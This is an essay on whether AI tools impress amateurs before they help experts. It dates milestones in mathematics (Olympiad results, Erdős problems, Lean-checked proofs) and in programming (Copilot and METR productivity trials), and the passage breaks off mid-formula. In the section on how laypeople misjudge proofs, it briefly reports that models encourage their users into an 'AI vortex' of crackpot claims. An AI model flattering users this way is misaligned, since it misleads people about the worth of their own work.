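# AI tools that impress amateurs first and help experts later: the pattern and its evidence

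## The claim and how to measure it

AI tools can impress the general public well before they are of much use to professionals. A chatbot may produce a page of mathematics or a short computer program that looks remarkable to someone who could not have written it. A mathematician or programmer may find errors in it, or find nothing they could not have done faster alone. Some people who forecast AI progress use the rule of thumb that once an AI tool's work in a field impresses laypeople, the tool will transform the work of that field's experts within a few years.

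People who propose the rule mainly cite mathematics and programming, and in both cases they count from the release of OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 in March 2023. Computer-aided design (CAD, software for drawing machine parts and buildings) and machine-learning research are newer possible examples, and both are still in progress.

A layperson, or amateur, is someone who can't do a field's professional work or reliably judge its quality. A domain expert does that work professionally at a high level. The same person can be an expert in one field and a layperson in another. For example, a first-rate mathematician is usually a layperson in gearbox design.

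### GPT-4, agents and benchmarks

GPT-4 is a language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described in 2023 how such a model generates text. The user types a few words as context. The model adds a word that is likely to follow, then repeats the process with the longer context. No step checks whether the answer is true. The model therefore produces fluent text more easily than correct text, and a layperson can judge only the fluency.

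An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a CAD program. An agent repairing software can run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 typically returned text and the user had to do the rest. So the tool that first impresses the public in a field is often not the one that later helps experts. The rule that AI tools impress amateurs first and help experts later therefore applies to a whole line of tools, and anyone who relies on it also assumes that the line will keep improving.

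Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. BenchCAD is a benchmark for design work. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, describes its core test as 100 cases across six kinds of task, including rebuilding parts from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, scored 0.835 on BenchCAD with tools, against 0.444 for the previous version.

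A jump like that is good evidence that the model has improved, but much weaker evidence of how much working engineers gain. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The attempts to measure the gap so far are odd, and include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

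### Origin, and two versions of the rule

The rule has no agreed author or standard wording. A similar claim appears in *sil's shortform*, an undated note by sil on the forum LessWrong. There, sil writes that, roughly speaking, the first models astounded laypeople while specialists scoffed, whereas with current releases the layperson "can't see much improvement while specialists are astounded". The claim isn't tied to a particular field or number of years. Unlike the rule, it includes the idea that laypeople lose the ability to tell good work from better work. If sil is right, a forecaster gets one usable signal per field from the public's reaction and should pay little attention to its reaction to later releases.

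The rule is easier to satisfy if tools only have to become useful to experts, not transformative. In this weak form, experts gain from the tools on some real tasks within a few years, after counting the time they spend checking the output. In the strong form, the tools change how most experts in the field work or what those experts can achieve. A structural engineer who lets a model draft the site report and does everything else as before has a useful tool. The tool would be transformative if most structural engineers came to spend their days specifying and checking designs that agents drew. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank study for European policymakers, notes that definitions of transformative impact vary across the literature.

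The weak form may hold more often, because usefulness to an expert depends largely on what the model can do, while transformation also depends on employers, clients, regulators and habit. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including the move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not. A forecaster with a good record on what models can do may likewise have no special insight into whether they will transform a profession. Nardo is writing about politics and culture rather than professions, so the parallel is only suggestive.

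### Three dates

Forecasters often misunderstand one another because they are timing different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the time until someone develops a system with particular capabilities from the time until AI has some impact in the physical world. Testing the rule within a single field requires three dates: when tools first impress laypeople, when they become useful to experts, and when they become transformative. The lag runs from the first date to either of the others, and a claim about it means little unless it specifies which.

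The first lay impression is the date when many laypeople began to find an AI tool's work in a field impressive. News coverage, user numbers and comments from non-specialists who tried the tool help establish this date. Advertising distorts this evidence. CFG quotes a definition of hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion". People can be in that state without having seen any of the tool's work, so only reactions to its actual output should count.

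Laypeople also see only part of a field. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, divides mathematics into puzzle-solving and idea-generating, which means coming up with new concepts. Solving a famous problem impresses outsiders because they can grasp that it was hard. A new concept mostly doesn't impress them, because it can take years or decades to find out whether it was a good one. Laypeople's first impression of AI in mathematics is therefore based on its puzzle-solving.

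Wins in public contests can also be mistaken for evidence that experts benefit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2026) list machine victories over champions at chess in 1997, the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and the board game Go in 2016, followed by gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is for school pupils, and mathematicians don't solve such problems for a living. A medal there can help to date lay people's impression of AI at mathematics, but it doesn't show when mathematicians began to benefit.

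Reactions to later releases are even noisier. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users petitioned for the return of an older model, according to *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an essay on computer scientist Cal Newport's website. The commentator Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Neither reaction is strong evidence of whether the model could help a specialist with a hard problem.

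The best evidence of when a tool becomes useful to experts is a controlled trial. Researchers recruit experts, give them real tasks, randomly choose which tasks they may do with the tool, and compare the time taken and the quality of the results. The difference, called the uplift, is how much faster or better people work with the tool than without it. The measured time includes checking and repairing the output, which a demonstration doesn't show. But trials take months, and the models tested may be out of date by the time anyone reads the results.

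Expert testimony arrives sooner but is harder to interpret. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers readers who disputed Patel's forecast of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by 2030. One of them, who uses AI at work every day, told him that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel himself has argued for a year and a half that current tools are less productive because they cannot learn as workers do. Such testimony is more useful when the expert names the task and the model and estimates how long the task would have taken without AI.

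Adoption figures can overstate how much AI has transformed a field. *How Engineering Leaders Can Avoid AI Pilot Purgatory* (Heiny, 2026) draws on a survey by SimScale, which sells engineering simulation software, that found high adoption of AI among engineering firms but few firms with mature programmes. A firm that has bought licences and run a pilot may count as an adopter even if its engineers work much as they did before. To establish a transformation, one would also want to know how much of the field's work uses the tools, and whether experts now finish things they could not before.

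It helps to write all these criteria down before looking at the cases. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say they will pay attention when AI does some dramatic thing, then name a different thing once it has. Enthusiasts can cheat in the opposite direction by calling any use of a tool a transformation.

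### The rule as a conditional probability

A traditional forecasting question asks whether something will happen. A conditional one asks how likely it is if something else happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The rule has the same shape. Write *I* for the year of the first lay impression in a field, *U* for the year in which tools become useful to its experts, and *T* for the year in which they become transformative. The strong form is then a claim that the following probability is high:

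P(*T* ≤ *t* + *L* | *I* = *t*, *U* > *t*)

This is the probability that AI tools have transformed the experts' work by year *t* + *L*, given that they first impressed lay people in year *t* and had not helped the experts by then. Without the last condition, a field where the experts benefited first would count as a success for the rule. The weak form replaces *T* with *U*. A tool has to be useful before it can be transformative in the rule's sense, so for any given *L* the strong form can't be more probable than the weak form.

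Anyone testing the rule has to choose a value for *L*, which stands for "a few years". Without a limit on *L*, the rule could never fail, since its defenders could always ask for more time. Giving a probability for several values of *L* is more informative than saying "a few years", because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, does this for a different lag, the time between AI being able to handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that this gap will be under one year, 50% that it will be under four and 75% that it will be under ten.

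Even a high probability would not show that lay impressions help predict which fields AI tools will transform. AI is improving in many fields at once, and experts may get good tools just as quickly in a field that never impressed laypeople. Suppose, hypothetically, that tools transformed eight of ten fields within five years of a first lay impression, but also eight of ten comparable fields in which laypeople had noticed nothing. The impressions would then give a forecaster no useful information.

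Very fast progress would make this problem worse. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If that happened, AI could overtake experts in most fields at about the same time, whatever laypeople had thought of earlier tools.

### False alarms and missed cases

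A false alarm is a tool that impresses laypeople but does not benefit experts within *L* years. The notes to a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, warn against "trusting surface model impressiveness". But a false alarm and a true one can look alike at the start. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, written by someone who follows AI closely, admits: "I dunno what's missing, but something is". It adds that exactly what AI still cannot do is getting harder to put into words. A layperson is even less able to judge whether the missing piece will take one year or ten.

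In a missed case, experts benefit first and the public notices later or never. Missed cases do not lower the conditional probability above, because it covers only fields where the lay impression came first. Counting them requires a second figure, the share of all fields transformed by AI in which laypeople were impressed beforehand. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose AI transformed every field in which it had impressed laypeople, but laypeople had noticed nothing early on in most of the fields it transformed. Someone who waited for the public's reaction would always be right to act on it, but would be late to respond to most of the transformations.

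Some fields fit neither description yet because a tool has impressed laypeople but too little time has passed to say whether the rule holds. With *L* at five years, a field where a tool first impressed laypeople in 2025 stays undecided until 2030 unless its experts benefit sooner. Counting the quick successes but leaving out the undecided cases would make the rule look stronger than the evidence supports.

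Mathematics is a short example of how to estimate these dates. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) remarks that a "normal person" may feel that AI has been good at mathematics for a long time. For "real" mathematics, dynomight remembers language models as toys in 2024, sometimes useful in early autumn 2025, and "holy god" by early 2026. If the first lay impression dates from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the lag to usefulness was about two and a half years, ending within weeks of the public's lukewarm reception of GPT-5. The date of transformation is harder to fix. dynomight reports that many people now find AI almost impossible to do without, but puts the personal gain in productivity at around 50% and still works more or less the old way, with AI doing certain parts. These are one person's recollections, so they can't establish what changed for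 most mathematicians.

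## Mathematics: from GPT-4 to proofs of famous problems

Course results, competition scores, blog posts and proofs since 2022 show fairly clearly when AI tools became useful to mathematicians, and they are a more reliable basis for dates than one blogger's memory. It is harder to settle whether the tools have transformed mathematics, partly because mathematicians disagree about what their work is for.

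### Before 2025: fluent prose, bad arithmetic

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), a mathematics student in Britain, remembers a program that could write fluent prose but still fail at basic arithmetic. The reputation for bad arithmetic persisted after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls people mocking the leading models of a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers consistently. The University of Toronto mathematician Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems in September 2023 could not even add two numbers reliably.

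Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician at Harvard, thinks arithmetic is the wrong test of AI because people can add numbers with a calculator. A better test is his graduate course on nonlinear partial differential equations, which describe things like fluid flow and are often very hard to solve. In autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, AI solved 30 to 50 percent of the problems from the first three weeks, according to Harvard's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*. "It was fine, but it wasn't that great," Brenner said.

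A student who can't get started on a set of problems may be very glad to have a model that solves 40 percent of them. A professor who already knows the answers gains nothing from it, and a researcher who doesn't know them has to work out which of the model's answers are right.

When Brenner taught the course again in spring 2025, AI could solve its hardest problems, a change that had taken about 18 months. He replaced traditional homework with an assignment to invent problems that a good AI model couldn't solve and have a classmate verify them. By the end of the semester, the students had written nearly 700 problems. But somebody already knows how to solve the problems set in a course, so AI's success on them shows little about its ability to do research.

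A few research mathematicians had gained from AI before GPT-4. In 2021 DeepMind researchers used machine learning to find new relationships between knot invariants, numbers used to tell knots apart. Researchers at Harvard fed data about elliptic curves, a family of equations important in cryptography, into machine-learning systems and found patterns that nobody had thought to look for. These systems were specialised for problems with large datasets. The usual argument treats language models as a separate line of tools, which seems reasonable, since a mathematician without a suitable dataset had no use for the earlier systems. If we count those systems, mathematics doesn't fit the pattern of amateurs first and experts later.

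### 2025: Olympiad medals and the first real help

Two Google DeepMind models reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold, which made headlines. Both companies had used unreleased experimental systems, and the models available to mathematicians were much weaker.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned to assess its own model, reports that Grok 4 earned 12 percent of the marks from independent graders on the 2025 Olympiad problems, or 21 percent with a prompt that drew out longer answers. The unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google had earned about 83 percent. Someone who read about their gold medals and then tried a public model would have found it much weaker, but the gap was partly due to prompting technique. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported matching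 the gold-medal score with Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro by arranging the prompts carefully. Experts also rated the first five of that year's six problems unusually easy.

Even winning a gold medal was far from doing research. In the days after the announcement, Litt warned that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but allowed that some or all of them might be solved soon.

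Mathematicians were already getting modest help. When Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan wrote *Large Language Models in Math* in August 2025, he had been experimenting with language models for three years. Pixton (2025) found them helpful for writing code to test examples, searching for relevant papers and typesetting. Two professional mathematicians whom Epoch AI hired to try Grok 4 also valued it for finding literature. Experts do these tasks as part of their work, so the help meets the definition of useful, even though the tasks are not mathematics proper.

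Help with proofs came within weeks. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson published *The QMA Singularity*, a blog post about a paper he had written with Freek Witteveen. The paper concerns QMA, a class of problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check. Aaronson got stuck on one step and asked GPT-5. He saw that its first answer was wrong and explained the mistake. The model tried again, and within about half an hour it had suggested a function that made the step work. Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen would have found a solution themselves in a week or two. This is strong expert testimony, but the outcome depended on Aaronson's expertise, since an amateur would probably have accepted the first answer.

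dynomight also dates the first useful help to that autumn, and remembers language models doing "a lot of stuff" within weeks.

dynomight's estimate of a 50 percent gain in productivity looks small, given that AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours. The explanation is that proving things is only part of the job. A mathematician also has to think of theorems worth proving, write them up and reorganise the argument until it is clear. Suppose AI makes some steps almost instant and leaves the rest as they were. If those steps used to take a fraction *f* of the working time, the overall speed-up is

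1 / (1 − *f*)

If AI eliminated a third of a mathematician's work (*f* = 1/3), including some of the hardest parts, the speed-up would be 1.5, so the mathematician would be only 50 percent more productive. Understanding the result also takes time, and dynomight counts it as part of doing mathematics.

In August 2026 Pixton (2026) reported a smaller gain than dynomight. Coding and literature searches had never taken up much of his time, so doing them faster made little difference. He wanted help understanding mathematics, and he thought 2026 was the year in which some interaction with language models became a small net benefit for that. Pixton and dynomight are only two people, with different habits, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial on research mathematicians. The testimony supports the claim that the models became useful in about September 2025, but it can't establish the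 size of the average gain.

### 2026: famous problems

In 2026 an amateur used GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, to settle an open problem from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of questions, many of them easy to state. The problem concerned primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture and proved it in his doctorate, said the model's solution came from The Book, Erdős's name for an imaginary volume that holds the most elegant proof of every theorem. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

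That description was soon out of date. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to mid-May 2026, when it started to become clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* was citing the unit distance problem, an Erdős question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as proof that AI could make highly significant contributions on its own.

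In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, picked out two. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that, judging from talks he had heard, finding one was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The other concerned how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when each line between two points is given one of *k* colours. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that settled in his lifetime.

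Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples, single objects that break a general rule. He was wary of concluding that models are good at searching for odd objects and weaker at proving general truths, in part because it isn't always clear what a counterexample is. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, he found one number beyond which there are no exceptions, and so refuted the claim that exceptions go on for ever. But nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, because all the difficulty lies in the general argument.

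Gowers also doubted that models were better than humans at every part of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have produced a flood of results.

Two months later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October it released solutions to 372 open problems in one day. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, counted 722 papers in the release. Several of the papers answered questions about percolation, the mathematics of how fluids seep through random networks, that he had tried and failed to answer in the 1990s and early 2000s.

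Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI listed 63 percent of the problems in the release as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they priced very roughly at $100 to $1,000. This matters for the rule because a working mathematician could afford the same kind of help at that price. They also found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which is strong evidence against the theory that Gowers had questioned.

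On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Three days later Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, and OpenAI released its own proof within hours. In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) describes the VP versus VNP question as a warm-up for P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

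djbinder's count of resolved problems is more useful than a list of successes, which can mislead by leaving out the problems that stayed open. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

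An older study gives a rough check on how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time to solve them fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 open problems after *t* years is

100 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/100))

The formula gives about 21 for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's finding of fewer than 32. It gives about 0.35 for half a year, and the actual figure of 32 is about ninety times higher. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns that its data are probably biased, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large.

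### How laypeople misjudge proofs

John D. Cook, a mathematical consultant, regularly gets email from amateurs who believe they have solved a famous problem, and more and more of them have used AI. In *AI is an intelligence multiplier*, he describes the typical correspondent as someone who claims to have proved the Collatz conjecture with ChatGPT but, not being a mathematician, wants help checking the proof. Cook calls the proofs he receives "rubbish". The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A child can test this on small numbers, which makes the problem look easier than it is.

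A proof fails if any step is wrong, and the wrong step usually looks like the others. Epoch AI found examples of this in Grok 4's work on the 2025 US Olympiad. One problem involved infinitely many cities marked on a plane. Grok 4 connected this problem to Gabriel graphs, a standard way of joining up points that contestants probably would not have known, but then made an inference that holds only for finitely many cities. A layperson would probably have been impressed by the Gabriel graphs and missed the error.

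In another problem, people had to share out cupcakes so that each person got enough of what they liked. The model turned the question into geometry, misapplied a theorem and proved that one can share out fractions of cupcakes, although the problem asked for whole ones. This result was true and fairly close to the question, and someone who only skimmed the argument could easily have accepted it.

Models also tend to encourage their users. *Interview with Micah Zarin* advises a young mathematician to be very critical of what language models tell him, and warns of an "AI vortex" that is turning many people into crackpots. Amateurs' enthusiasm about AI proofs could therefore have begun well before the proofs were any good, and may have continued unchanged when they improved.

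Cook also concludes that AI multiplies the ability people already have. He argues that someone who didn't understand the Navier–Stokes problem could not have directed AI to solve it. That may be right about Navier–Stokes, but the primitive-set problem is a counterexample to the general claim, because an amateur obtained a proof that impressed a leading specialist. The amateur could not judge whether the proof was correct and beautiful, so Lichtman's opinion was very valuable. By 2026, then, an amateur could sometimes produce research mathematics but could not recognise it without an expert's help.

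### What machine-checked proof changes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes the proof as a chain of steps. A small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the proof reads well.

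Lean would have rejected the cupcake proof, because a result about fractions doesn't establish one about whole cupcakes. But if someone had carelessly written the formal statement so that it allowed fractions, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A person who understands the problem still has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

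Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow, expert work. In 2025 Michael Douglas, a researcher at Harvard, described automating it with language models as a hope people were just starting to pursue. The approach is attractive because the model does the tedious translation and Lean's checker catches the model's errors. By early September 2026 there was a complete Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that this news overtook a blog post he was about to write. By November, automatic translation was "changing math", according to a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

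The October results show both the value and the limits of Lean. OpenAI supplied complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of them, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Lean makes proofs easier for experts to check, and the effort of checking often determines whether an AI tool saves time at all. It also gives amateurs a better way to get experts to consider their work. If someone sends Cook a file on the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepts, he only needs to read the statement at the top to know whether to take it seriously.

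Lean doesn't show why a theorem is true, however. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Aaronson, who is married to her, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she asked an AI model called Astra to gather basic claims scattered through the text. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the day after the release it appeared that no human had understood it or almost any of the other proofs.

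### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog (Tao, 2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

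The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about the proof, simplifying it and connecting it to older work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories say AI companies instead treat these problems as a benchmark, rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or due credit to earlier work, and leaving others to do the rest. They fear that if no one takes on that work, the ideas will never become part of mathematics. By 13 September, almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed, according to Goedecke.

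Goedecke thinks the argument rests on the unestablished premise that AI solves problems "the hard way" without producing new ideas. There is some early evidence against it. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that there was a lot to learn from it. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that two of OpenAI's solutions used a trick of his own in unexpected places, and called them deeply creative. But these reactions came in the first days, and it will take much longer to find out whether people can extract the ideas and reuse them. Goedecke also points out that an AI proof should make a human one easier to find, because mathematicians will know they aren't trying to prove something false.

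Gowers is not among the 25 original signatories. He and the physicist Edward Witten belong to the advisory group that recommended releasing the October results. In his August essay, Gowers discusses which problems models can solve and calls the ten results extraordinarily impressive. This is compatible with Tao's position, because a mathematician can admire the solutions and still think that the profession exists to produce something else.

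Some mathematicians had held that view for years. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that the real innovation in his best preprint was a pair of definitions and the language built around them. The main theorem mattered less to him, and the preprint was never published in a journal. Mathematicians also haven't always prized proofs above everything else. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) observes that the focus of mathematical communities has changed over the centuries. If AI makes theorems easy to produce, mathematicians may come to value good questions and clear explanations more.

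This makes "transformative" hard to apply to mathematics, because the word depends partly on what experts can achieve, and that could mean solving problems or understanding the mathematics. Measured by solved problems, the tools had clearly become transformative by October 2026 at the latest. For understanding, Pixton's report of a small benefit in August is better evidence than Lean certificates, however many there are.

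OpenAI produced the October results by running its own model on a list of problems, which is different from mathematicians achieving more in their own research. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis fits the definition better because an expert guided the search, although he has said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Aaronson expects the same abilities to spread quickly to anyone with a subscription.

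Evidence about working habits is patchier. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, describes a steady slide into relying on ChatGPT, which she calls doping. Mathematicians first asked it to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph. Later they could ask it to do a calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student plans to leave research because the profession is turning into "something unrecognizable". Baker thinks machines are already better than humans in nearly all respects. He asks how hiring committees will judge candidates when a strong publication list no longer shows that someone is a strong mathematician.

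Many experts are also alarmed. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that in September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". Such alarm shows that experts expect their work to change, not that it already has. Tim Santens, another contributor to the collection of reactions in October, likewise predicted that mathematics "will have to undergo a massive transformation".

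Most of these commentators work in pure mathematics. Dutykh (2026), in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, argues that applied mathematicians have less to lose, because they work on other people's problems and don't build their identity around great conjectures. Most applied mathematicians are called engineers, actuaries or meteorologists. If they count as mathematicians, the resolution of famous conjectures is weak evidence of how most mathematicians spend their days.

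### The lag

September 2025 is a reasonable date for when AI became useful to mathematicians. It fits Aaronson's post and dynomight's recollection, and comes just after Pixton's first list. The transformation of mathematics could be dated to May 2026, when Plus Maths places the general realisation that AI could solve very hard problems, or more cautiously to October 2026, because by then the results covered most broad areas of mathematics and the cost of each was low.

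| Clock starts | Useful (September 2025) | Transformative, if from May 2026 | Transformative, if from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.8 years | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2 months | 10 months | 15 months |

The lag between impressing amateurs and helping experts is about the same whether it is measured from ChatGPT or from GPT-4. It shrinks to two months if it is measured from the Olympiad, and even that is doubtful, since Pixton had been using models for years and found them helpful for several tasks by August 2025. Experts may have begun to benefit before the gold medals, in which case mathematics would not test the rule that amateurs are impressed first.

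There is less evidence that AI's mathematics impressed amateurs early on than the popularity of the idea suggests. ChatGPT impressed people with its prose. GPT-4 may have impressed them with its mathematics, and dynomight's "normal person", who feels that AI has long been good at the subject, is weak evidence that it did. But the clearest memories of that period are of people laughing at models that could not multiply. Surveys or news coverage from 2023 would help, particularly if they separated mathematics from chatbots' other abilities.

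If the lag is counted from GPT-4's release, the weak form of the rule holds for any *L* of two and a half years or more. The strong form fails if *L* is three years but holds if it is four, with either date for transformation. A mathematician who agrees with Tao that understanding is what counts might accept neither date. In that case, the lag would be 3.7 years as of December 2026 and still growing, and with *L* at five years, the transformation would have to happen by March 2028 for the rule to hold.

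## Programming: from code snippets to agents that do whole tasks

Mathematics has no controlled trials, but researchers have been timing programmers with and without AI since 2022. Their trials make programming the best-documented case for the rule. They also complicate it, because the earliest found a large gain for professionals about six months before the public learned from ChatGPT that AI could write code.

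### Code completion and chatbots

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, released its AI tool Copilot to the public in June 2022. Copilot works inside a code editor, where it reads the code around the cursor and suggests the next line or a whole function, which the programmer accepts or rejects. People who couldn't program had no reason to open a code editor, so few of them saw it.

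ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let anyone ask in plain English for a web page or a simple game and get code with a confident explanation. Within a week, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT because they looked plausible but were too often wrong. The launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 included a demo that could impress viewers who knew no programming. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a rough sketch of a website in a notebook, and the model wrote the code for a working version.

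Without supervision, the same model could do very little. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Professionals had to fit its snippets into larger programs and fix calls to functions that didn't exist.

Even snippets could save time on the right task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and gave a randomly chosen 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The toy version only had to turn one piece of text into another,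 with no real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass, and they were timed until it passed them all.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 percent. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers didn't examine the quality of the code. When asked how much time Copilot saves, both groups guessed 35 percent on average, although the control group had only watched a one-minute demonstration.

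*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of Copilot studies, cites one in which Copilot cut effort by about 70 percent for simple tasks but only around 20 percent for more complex ones.

### The trial in which AI made experts slower

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested AI in much less favourable conditions. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

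Each developer listed real bugs and new features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI for each task, and allowed it for 136 of the 246. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The recorded time included any changes that a reviewer asked for.

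The researchers calculated the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

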